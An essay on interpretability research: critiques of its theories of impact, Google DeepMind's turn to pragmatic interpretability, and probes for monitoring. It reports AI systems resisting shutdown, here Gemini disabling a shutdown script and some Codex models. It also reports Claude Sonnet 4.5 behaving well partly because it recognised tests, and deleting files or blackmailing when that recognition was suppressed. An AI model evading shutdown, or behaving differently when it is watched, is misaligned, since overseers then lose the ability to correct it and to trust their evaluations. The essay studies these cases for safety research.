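The premise about objectives has some force when one tool has to serve several purposes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text so that the tool would write fewer descriptions. This made it steadily worse at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. When the model had invented a record without disclosing it, averaging helped the tool reveal this, until the stretch grew longer than the invented passage. Every ability they tracked improved early in training, but later some kept improving while others declined.

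No single version of the tool was best for everything, but researchers can adjust it for each purpose with little extra work. Charbel-Raphaël's premise would matter more if each theory of impact required a separate research effort. He later came to see the premise as less important.

His objection to listing features has held up better. If researchers find a feature that responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a dangerous weapon. A list of features also doesn't distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A model could even be deceptive without having any current thought of deception for a tool to find. Charbel-Raphaël quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need to plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power might have no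 plan to do so, but might still seize it when the opportunity came.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published evidence that such a list may at least be easier to make than most researchers had believed. He had helped to popularise the view that many neurons are polysemantic, a famous example being a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that this neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison may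 be with his new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives as about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons.

Nanda's response was close to an old objection from Charbel-Raphaël, who worried that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fired together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata's result therefore weakens doubts about whether people can label the parts of a network, but not the premise that labels alone would fail to reveal danger.

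Charbel-Raphaël has largely withdrawn the premise about capabilities. In 2023 he noted that work on induction heads had already led to better model architectures, and he feared that useful findings would soon be too dangerous to publish. More than a year later he thought he had probably been wrong about the overall harm, since interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities. He remained more worried about a false sense of control. Stephen Casper, another critic of the field, had reported a policy memo that called safety advocates silly because mechanistic interpretability was supposedly solved.

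The facts about induction heads can also count in the field's favour. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites the same kind of architectural improvement as a success and urges colleagues to make more. He and Charbel-Raphaël may agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether better models are a benefit or a drawback, and a theory of impact has to include a position on that question.

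### The replies

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much effort working backwards from the outcomes they want, and too little looking for questions on which they can get useful feedback. Interpretability seemed to him the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which was reason enough to pursue it. (He raised a similar objection in 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing projects by their expected impact.)

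In the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël answered that Ngo's argument proves too much, because one still has to examine a research direction's particular merits and difficulties. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. This criterion rules out some research without requiring an account of how the work would lower risk. But history is biased evidence for open-ended inquiry, since people remember the inquiries that transformed the world more than those that led nowhere.

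Ngo's criterion doesn't clearly favour interpretability either, because other methods might provide understanding better. Another commenter argued that anyone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on mathematical theories of it, and use interpretability to find out where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that the leading theories could explain how networks relate to the real world. A third participant gave the example of a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which forms an internal model of the board that most existing theories would not predict.

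Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described interpretability as a bet on "new affordances", or new things that alignment researchers could do. For example, two AI systems in a debate might criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Another affordance would be finding out why an AI had done something alarming, which his colleagues later called the science of misalignment. Shah did not usually choose current projects by working back from such uses, because he thought it very hard to predict which affordances years of research would produce. He preferred to push the limits of what interpretability could do and watch for uses along the way. He also favoured practical tasks, mainly because a researcher who misunderstands a model will fail at them, and less because interpretability already beat other methods.

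Charbel-Raphaël had also objected that researchers could use interpretability to improve capabilities, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool might learn to fool it. Shah replied that both objections apply to any technique for building aligned models. He suspected that Charbel-Raphaël opposed the whole project of building such models and wanted a very long pause instead. This was close to right, since Charbel-Raphaël's own agenda was to slow AI development by promoting a culture of safety, then wait a couple of decades. Their dispute over interpretability was therefore partly about the theory of impact for the entire field.

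Other replies set a lower standard for interpretability to meet. Abram Demski, who was considering more interpretability research, read the critique to see whether it would dissuade him, and it mostly didn't. He thought much of it amounted to the complaint that existing work was unimpressive, which researchers could answer by doing better work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to the claim that interpretability would fail to improve safety in the vast majority of possible futures. A single story with a reasonable chance of being true is enough to refute this claim. The essay's story compares networks to a bridge. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge is stable without tracking every crystal in the steel. If deception is a high-level behaviour similarly insulated from low-level details, and only a few such behaviours are active at each token, checking every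 token might take little compute.

The essay does not call this likely, or rank interpretability above coordination or ordinary testing. It therefore refutes a blanket dismissal of interpretability but does not answer Charbel-Raphaël's advice about where people should work. He and his critics disagreed only modestly in practice. He wanted some interpretability research to continue, and Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

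Nanda largely sided with Ngo and Shah. Looking back at his list, he still agreed with its main point that interpretability could help in a number of ways. He went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact from day to day or just try to do good science, but he preferred having several in mind to working backwards from one specific, fragile theory.

### How much protection do many routes give?

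Nanda's preference is sensible if the theories fail for different reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are nineteen routes to lower risk and that each has a 5 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

or about 62 percent. Now suppose instead that every route depends on one prerequisite, which has a 20 percent chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 25 percent chance, independently of the others. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, but the chance that at least one works is now

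0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁹) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percent. Someone who rated the nineteen routes one by one would give the same ratings in both cases and would miss the difference.

The two cases also respond differently to criticism:

| | Independent routes | Routes with a shared prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| All nineteen routes remain | 62% | 20% |
| A critic refutes ten of them | 37% | 18% |
| New evidence halves the chance of the prerequisite | does not apply | 10% |

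When an agenda's theories of impact share a prerequisite, a critic can refute more than half of them and hardly change the agenda's prospects, so answering them one by one is an inefficient way to attack it. Charbel-Raphaël's doubts about whether anyone could reliably find deception inside a network matter more than most of his nineteen or so verdicts on individual theories, because several of the theories depend on being able to do this.

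The theories of impact on Nanda's list all depend on the empirical hypothesis that studying a model's internals adds something to studying its outputs. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on the critique, thought mechanistic interpretability would probably need much more than that. In his view, researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and account for about 90 percent of what training had put into it. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages. He believed the field was very far from this standard, because published explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models even though researchers had chosen favourable cases.

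If Greenblatt is right, most of the routes on Nanda's list are closer to the 20 percent case than to the 62 percent one. But he exempted methods that start from a question about the whole model instead of building up from its smallest parts. If four of the nineteen routes use such methods and don't need the prerequisite, the chance that at least one of the nineteen works rises from 20 to about 35 percent, because those four can succeed even when the others all fail together.

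Cammarata's result bears directly on the prerequisite. If most neurons have one main meaning, every theory that depends on reading neurons becomes more plausible, even if its claims about regulators or rival companies stay the same. In the example, doubling the chance of the prerequisite to 40 percent would double the chance that some route works. People disagree about how much the result should change that chance. An OpenAI employee thought the essay might come to mark a major moment in scientific history, but Nanda called it "not a significant update" to the big picture and thought its standard for a single meaning was too loose.

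The value of all nineteen routes also depends on how good the alternatives to interpretability are. If behavioural testing became good enough for every purpose on the list, the routes would all lose most of their value, even if interpretability worked perfectly.

### Why interpretability continued

The agenda has survived a demanding version of the removal test. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, even though Nanda told him in 2025 that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that confidence collapsed in 2024 and 2025, after different teams mapped the same model and reported different results, but that newer techniques have since made the field exciting again. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February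 2026.

Even if the attacks on interpretability's theories of impact failed, that doesn't explain why the field kept growing, because it grew before it had the successes that might answer them. At most, researchers were right to expect those successes. Charbel-Raphaël did retract his claim that interpretability was likely to be harmful on balance, and natural language autoencoders have since given auditors a capability they lacked. But more than a year after his critique, he still could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed more conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. In August 2025 Potts wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, although he was optimistic in the long run. His example was the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o that year. People detected it from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later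 stages of training and the system prompt, without studying the model's internals as far as anyone outside the company knows.

Curiosity explains more of why an agenda can survive the refutation of its theories of impact. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) sorts his laboratory's research by motive. Some of it aims to detect when a model's statements differ from its internal knowledge, some to help people learn from AI, and some to find out what thinking is. He defends the last kind even where it has no practical use, and compares it to Galileo pointing a telescope at the night sky when Venetian senators valued the instrument for spotting distant ships. One reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great questions of his day. Bau agreed and added context about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. In that version of the story,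 Galileo's curiosity was guided by a hypothesis, though not by a theory of impact.

Researchers with such motives would lose little if every safety argument failed. Potts even advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and points to its value for linguistics and cognitive science.

Careers presumably matter too. Charbel-Raphaël recalls first asking himself how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, then taking up interpretability without many further questions. He still teaches it early in his seminar because it catches students' attention better than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. Once researchers have skills that companies and investors pay for, they have reasons to continue whether or not the work reduces risk.

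Researchers can also replace their justifications. The Google DeepMind team kept its skills and chose new theories of impact to suit them. It described its way of working and those theories in separate essays because it expected some readers to accept one and reject the other.

A justification that comes after the fact can still be true and can still matter, and some people have changed course when theirs failed. The DeepMind team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after poor results on practical tasks. Two safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, had partly moved away from interpretability by 2023, and Charbel-Raphaël suspected that Redwood had done so because other methods worked better. Charbel-Raphaël himself left technical work to co-found the French Center for AI Safety. Theories of impact thus seem to influence which projects a team drops and which researchers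 leave, though the agenda continues with those who remain.

Nobody has yet rejected every theory of impact at once, not even Charbel-Raphaël. In 2023 he still thought one might work, that interpretability could draw people into AI safety. When he reviewed his critique, he was less sure of that theory but had two new candidates: better control over what models do and the scientific value of understanding them.

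## What happens when a team chooses its work by purpose instead of method?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has tried to choose its work by purpose. For much of 2024, the team studied sparse autoencoders as a step towards ambitious interpretability, which aims for a full or nearly full understanding of how a network computes its outputs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that the team had moved to pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers apply their skills to chosen safety problems and judge the results on measurable tasks.

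The team gave two main reasons. The first was that models had become more interesting to study. For instance, researchers had speculated for years about models that behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples. The second was that complete reverse engineering still looked far off. A network often compensates when researchers disable one of its parts, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the part normally does. In 2025 Wiblin summarised how the view of the team's leader, Neel Nanda, had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

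### From a theory of impact to a proxy task

The team begins with a theory of impact and looks for a problem that someone must solve for the theory to work. Solving that problem becomes the project's North Star, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. A North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can work on it directly. The team therefore chooses a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models and which should track progress towards the North Star. These are some of the team's own examples:

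| Theory of impact | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can measure how aligned future models are | Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress such behaviour in a current model |
| Developers catch an AI that is scheming against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a secret goal and have researchers who don't know it find it |
| Developers catch an AI that is scheming against them | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as when a model has faked a test and someone asks about it |
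| Developers control what a model learns from fine-tuning | Prevent a model from learning a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data | Put a cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes three filters for choosing a problem, and only the first concerns purpose. The problem has to matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and be possible to study on current models. Method still affects the choice through the second filter, because the team looks for ways to reduce risk using what its members are unusually good at, such as manipulating a model's internals or investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth.

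Once they have a proxy task, researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). They develop more complicated methods only if these fail. The team calls this "method minimalism", and its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much simple methods can achieve. Gemini was solving maths problems on a computer due to shut down before Gemini had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The study's North Star was to tell real misalignment from behaviour with a harmless explanation.

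Looking inside such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers read its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and the researchers ended their investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

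A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches models that write something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's main safeguard is to ask whether success on the task would make researchers more confident about the North Star. The team should also keep looking for ways the task and the North Star could diverge, test its results on different kinds of input, and replace the task if it stops tracking the goal.

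These safeguards test the proxy task against the North Star, but the procedure has no similar test for the theory of impact, which the team expects to stay much the same throughout a project. A lie detector could pass every check and still make no difference if no developer acts on its warnings.

### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, the proxy task guides the work from the start. The researchers studying misleading cues in fine-tuning kept the same aim throughout, although they discarded several methods and datasets.

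In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity first and use a proxy task later to check what they found. One such project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider something. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider, rather than how. To test the idea, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

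The team recommends starting such projects in a setting that matters under several theories of impact, such as reasoning models or real examples of worrying behaviour. It also sets a time limit, usually two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that could validate what they have found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or extend it once, again with a limit. The task should not rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, an autoencoder component that appears to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, and it is better evidence if steering with a direction derived from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

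Two weeks is very little time for basic science, and Richard Ngo and Leo Gao have defended more ambitious research against this approach. Members of the team also disagree about how much undirected work the field should keep. In its defence, the team argues that researchers tend to stick with unproductive ideas for too long and that too many of them already prefer curiosity-driven work. Both claims are impressions, and the team admits that it struggles to tell how crowded ambitious interpretability is.

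### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Google DeepMind's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction that suppressed it most effectively came from a single pair of prompts.

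Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* confirms the figures, but only for one set of tests. These were 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files while nobody was keeping a log. The researchers tried fourteen directions, ten from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts. In one of the pairs, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing a test and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first:

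v = h(test) − h(conversation)

They then steered the model away from v at every token. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention testing less often. With most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent, and the highest rate was 8 or 9 percent. The effect was smaller on two other sets of tests:

| Test | How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
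|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was also better aligned than its predecessor. The 8 percent figure is rough, since eight cases in a hundred are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent. It was also the highest result from fourteen attempts, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to produce a visible effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recognising tests can hide misbehaviour than of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

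Another possibility is that the steering caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. To test whether any strong disturbance would do this, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder components and found no misaligned actions. These components had the same strength as the other autoencoder directions, but the strength of the prompt-pair directions varied. The control is therefore least exact for the prompt-pair directions, which are the kind that Google DeepMind singles out.

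A direction could also contain something besides test recognition, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies its misbehaviour. Google DeepMind also wonders whether the model was recognising tests specifically or fictional scenarios in general. Even if it was recognising tests, it was not necessarily deceiving anyone, because noticing a test might just have reminded it of its principles.

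Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to find out whether these representations matter without steering. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four autoencoder components predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance.

Google DeepMind overstates the case when it says that Anthropic's ability to test the model broke and that interpretability researchers fixed it. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model recognised them as tests too often for the company to trust its behaviour.

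Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it interpreted the test as one of strategic ability. Steering a model to suppress recognition might make it look better in such cases, so researchers need to know how the model interprets a test before they can interpret the result of steering. Hua has worked on a more controlled version of the problem, using models that researchers trained to act differently under evaluation, so that they can compare the effect of steering with a known answer.

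### Jack Lindsey's more exploratory approach

The Anthropic researchers reached their result without following Google DeepMind's procedure. Jack Lindsey, who leads the five-person team behind it, prefers to take an interesting question and try many tools until something makes sense. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people in the test scenarios more often.

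Setting a target in advance could have spoiled this result. Searching for the direction that caused the most blackmail might have created the misbehaviour the researchers were trying to measure. Aiming only to stop the model from mentioning tests would not have been enough, because several directions did that without causing any blackmail.

Another project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. Its members worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent the character. They needed that direction before they could set an objective task, such as testing whether strengthening it makes a model harder to manipulate.

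Google DeepMind presents the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a focused project, but the team that did it started from curiosity. Google DeepMind attributes the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. It thinks most researchers need stricter limits, which may be right. But this case supports checking discoveries on a task that matters, and gives little support to choosing the task first.

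### What practical tasks revealed about sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders is stronger evidence for its approach. In early 2024 the team mainly tried to make autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations more accurately while using few components for each input. The measurements improved, but the team feels it learned little about whether autoencoders would help it understand networks. Zero error would have been excellent, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller but not zero. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes such measurements for the same reason and recommends testing autoencoders on useful real-world tasks.

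Two studies did this in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used probes to predict the right answer from a language model's activations. Ordinary probes read the activations directly, while the autoencoder probes read only the 16 or 128 autoencoder components that differed most between the two classes.

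Researchers can easily make a new tool look good by trying many versions and reporting the best. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five standard methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. If autoencoder probes are useful, adding them to the quiver should improve test performance. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

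The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more when the data was poor, because a probe built from meaningful components should be less affected by flaws in the data. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. They also changed the test inputs, for instance by using another language. Autoencoder probes did not improve average results under any of these conditions.

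Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team looked more closely at a single task, using probes to detect when a user wanted a model to do something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They expected a probe with only a few meaningful components to work better on unfamiliar examples because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

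The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one autoencoder component could not fit the training data. With about 20 components, it did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This result leaves two possible explanations for why the autoencoder did worse than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the linear probe detects a mixture of many concepts. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder may have missed it. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information,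 which counts somewhat against the first explanation. Someone who wants a theory of how networks represent concepts would need to know which explanation is right. The team didn't need to know, because either one was a reason to spend less time on autoencoders, a decision it also based on several other negative results.

Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, so a probe could have learned to detect formatting instead of harmful intent. In another project, autoencoders revealed components that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with these components could make the model invent an answer, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*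 (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning. The components whose activity changes most are candidate causes of the model's misbehaviour.

But simpler methods sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues detected faults in datasets about as well without autoencoders. In the two auditing experiments described earlier, the AI investigators got little or no help from autoencoders.

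Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used autoencoders for both discovery and control. Autoencoder components for things like fake or suspicious content had become more active on the tests during training. Autoencoders had no clear advantage in suppressing the model's recognition of tests over pairs of prompts, which take far fewer resources to produce. Suppressing that recognition with either one autoencoder component or one prompt-pair direction increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in a set of 50 longer audits.

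### Beyond mechanistic interpretability

Google DeepMind says plainly that its new programme is not mechanistic interpretability but something broader. The new programme covers work that uses a model's internals, work that aims to understand its behaviour, and work that does both:

| | To understand behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, or monitoring a model with probes |
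| Does not use internals | Reading Gemini's chain of thought to explain why it resisted shutdown | Standard machine learning |

The team's new scope excludes only standard machine learning. Its main example was outside the old scope because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals more to control the model than to understand it.

The team no longer believes that methods that examine a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. It thinks that both kinds can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. Its members can now do useful work without assuming that a model's internals can reveal something its outputs cannot, the one hypothesis on which all nineteen of Nanda's theories of impact depended.

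Purpose did better than method on the removal test, since the team gave up its main research topic and its old standard of success but carried on. By the team's own account, though, its work was no longer the same line of research. The team's purpose also doesn't explain where it now draws the boundary of its work, because plenty of standard machine learning could make AI safer. The boundary depends more on the skills its members already had.

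The team says it does not much care what anyone calls it. In December 2025 it released a new set of autoencoders for other researchers and signed the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), as the "Language Model Interpretability Team". Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats the approach as a separate agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The names it lists include Lee Sharkey, who is better known for trying to reverse engineer networks, and the philosopher David Chalmers, which suggests that outsiders find it hard to say who belongs.

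### The premises behind the approach

One of the two premises Google DeepMind discusses is that the researchers' main priority is to make AGI go well. But the team says it would work in roughly the same way if it had a different goal. It thinks people who only want to understand networks would have less use for North Stars but should still test their insights on objective tasks. If so, much of what distinguishes the approach is a standard of evidence that researchers with quite different purposes could share.

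The other premise is that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team has two reasons. It thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and that this possibility is the most important one to influence. It also believes that research progresses faster with regular feedback, which would be true even if AGI were twenty years away. In practice, the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, according to Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's wider AGI safety team (*Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*).

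Ten years may be too long or too short, depending on the forecast. In November 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. If Legg is right, work that produces results only in the mid-2030s will probably come years after the first such systems. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. On that forecast, a ten-year limit could exclude slower research that would still arrive in time. The team's argument about feedback does not depend on either forecast.

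The proxy tasks also depend on today's models being somewhat similar to the first dangerous ones, which the team expects if AGI comes soon. The team accepts that someone who expects a very different kind of AI has reason to prefer more basic research, but it doubts that anyone can easily tell which basic findings would carry over.

### What the team produced in 2026

The team's clearest practical success is a set of probes that detect misuse. They grew out of the disappointing work on autoencoders, which included ordinary linear probes only for comparison. The linear probes worked so well that Smith and colleagues suggested using them to monitor models with little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they adapted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

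Their main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each, every other token scores −0.1, and the system flags any average above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is

(50 × 8 − 150 × 0.1) / 200 ≈ 1.9

so the system catches the request. If the same request is part of a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is

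(50 × 8 − 9,950 × 0.1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.06

and the system misses it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that look for the highest score, or for the highest average over a short stretch of text, so the rest of the document cannot dilute the signal.

The best probes were about as accurate as asking a language model to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. In the combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 percent of requests to a language model. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Determined attackers can still keep adjusting their requests until one gets through.

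Google DeepMind distinguished pragmatic interpretability from applied interpretability, which treats a present-day task, such as monitoring for misuse, as the goal rather than a proxy. The team's most widely used result is applied. Similar probes may one day help catch misaligned models, but this could be harder because a scheming model might hide its intentions, whereas a user's harmful request is visible in the prompt.

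In another project, the team waited for a good proxy. In December 2025 it thought detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words was extremely important, but it did not know enough about such models to study them productively. Six months later, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examined a real model that reasons partly in vectors. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on both the tokens and a vector for each position, and people cannot read these vectors directly.

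The researchers measured the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points where people can read its state. If the vectors are unreadable, the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding ordinary model. When the researchers restricted each vector to its eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability above 3 percent, the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. If people can read these tokens, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

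On 800 real user prompts, most of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold were recognisable guesses at the final text, though many of the eight most likely tokens were not. Reading each stage still doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next, because later tokens can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues warn that future models with a different design or training could be much harder to read.

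Some of the team's other work in 2026 did not use model internals. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, and developers usually follow it with further training that rewards good results. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups behaved very similarly on tests of misalignment, cheating and refusal. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it applies to other companies' models. One reader suggested that Gemini's later safety training might be ineffective.

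The finding suggested removing examples of bad behaviour from the fine-tuning data, but this often worked surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* considers seven possible explanations, using traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date. A practical problem had led the team back to a scientific question, this time about training rather than a network's internals. The interpretability team published both studies, but Shah and Farquhar list them under alignment work on Gemini rather than interpretability.

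## Can findings accumulate when researchers share a goal but not a theory?

In its study of failed filters, the DeepMind team took up a question from its previous study. This is cumulative progress on a small scale, in which later work uses, corrects or extends earlier results instead of starting again. Such progress is easier within one team, whose members can ask each other what a result meant, than among strangers who want the same outcome but disagree about how networks work.

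Findings can accumulate only if at least three conditions are met. First, results must take a form, such as a dataset, a trained model or a number, that other people can use even if they reject the author's assumptions. Second, researchers need agreed ways to compare results, because otherwise two teams can't tell whether they have contradicted each other. Third, some failures must rule out an idea, which they can't do if researchers can always blame the prompts, the layer or the size of the model.

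Interpretability researchers often struggle to compare results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers. One team may have shown that some activations correlate with a behaviour, and another that changing the activations changes the behaviour on average. Neither has shown that changing the activations would have altered one particular answer. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. That count depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures ambiguous wording more than mistaken claims.

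Some of the field's failures do rule something out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a popular circuit-tracing tool on a small logical model whose workings the researchers already knew. The tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step circuits with the same outputs. This gives anyone who uses the tool, whatever they believe about features, a reason not to treat matching outputs as proof that the tool has recovered the model's actual steps.

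### Kuhn's argument for shared solutions

Kuhn thought that scientists meet these conditions by sharing exemplars, the solved problems on which they model new solutions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists without shared exemplars have to justify their basic concepts and methods whenever they write.
2. Scientists who share exemplars can take those foundations for granted and start where the last paper ended.
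3. The exemplars show them which problems are worth attempting and what a solution looks like, so they can compare one another's answers.
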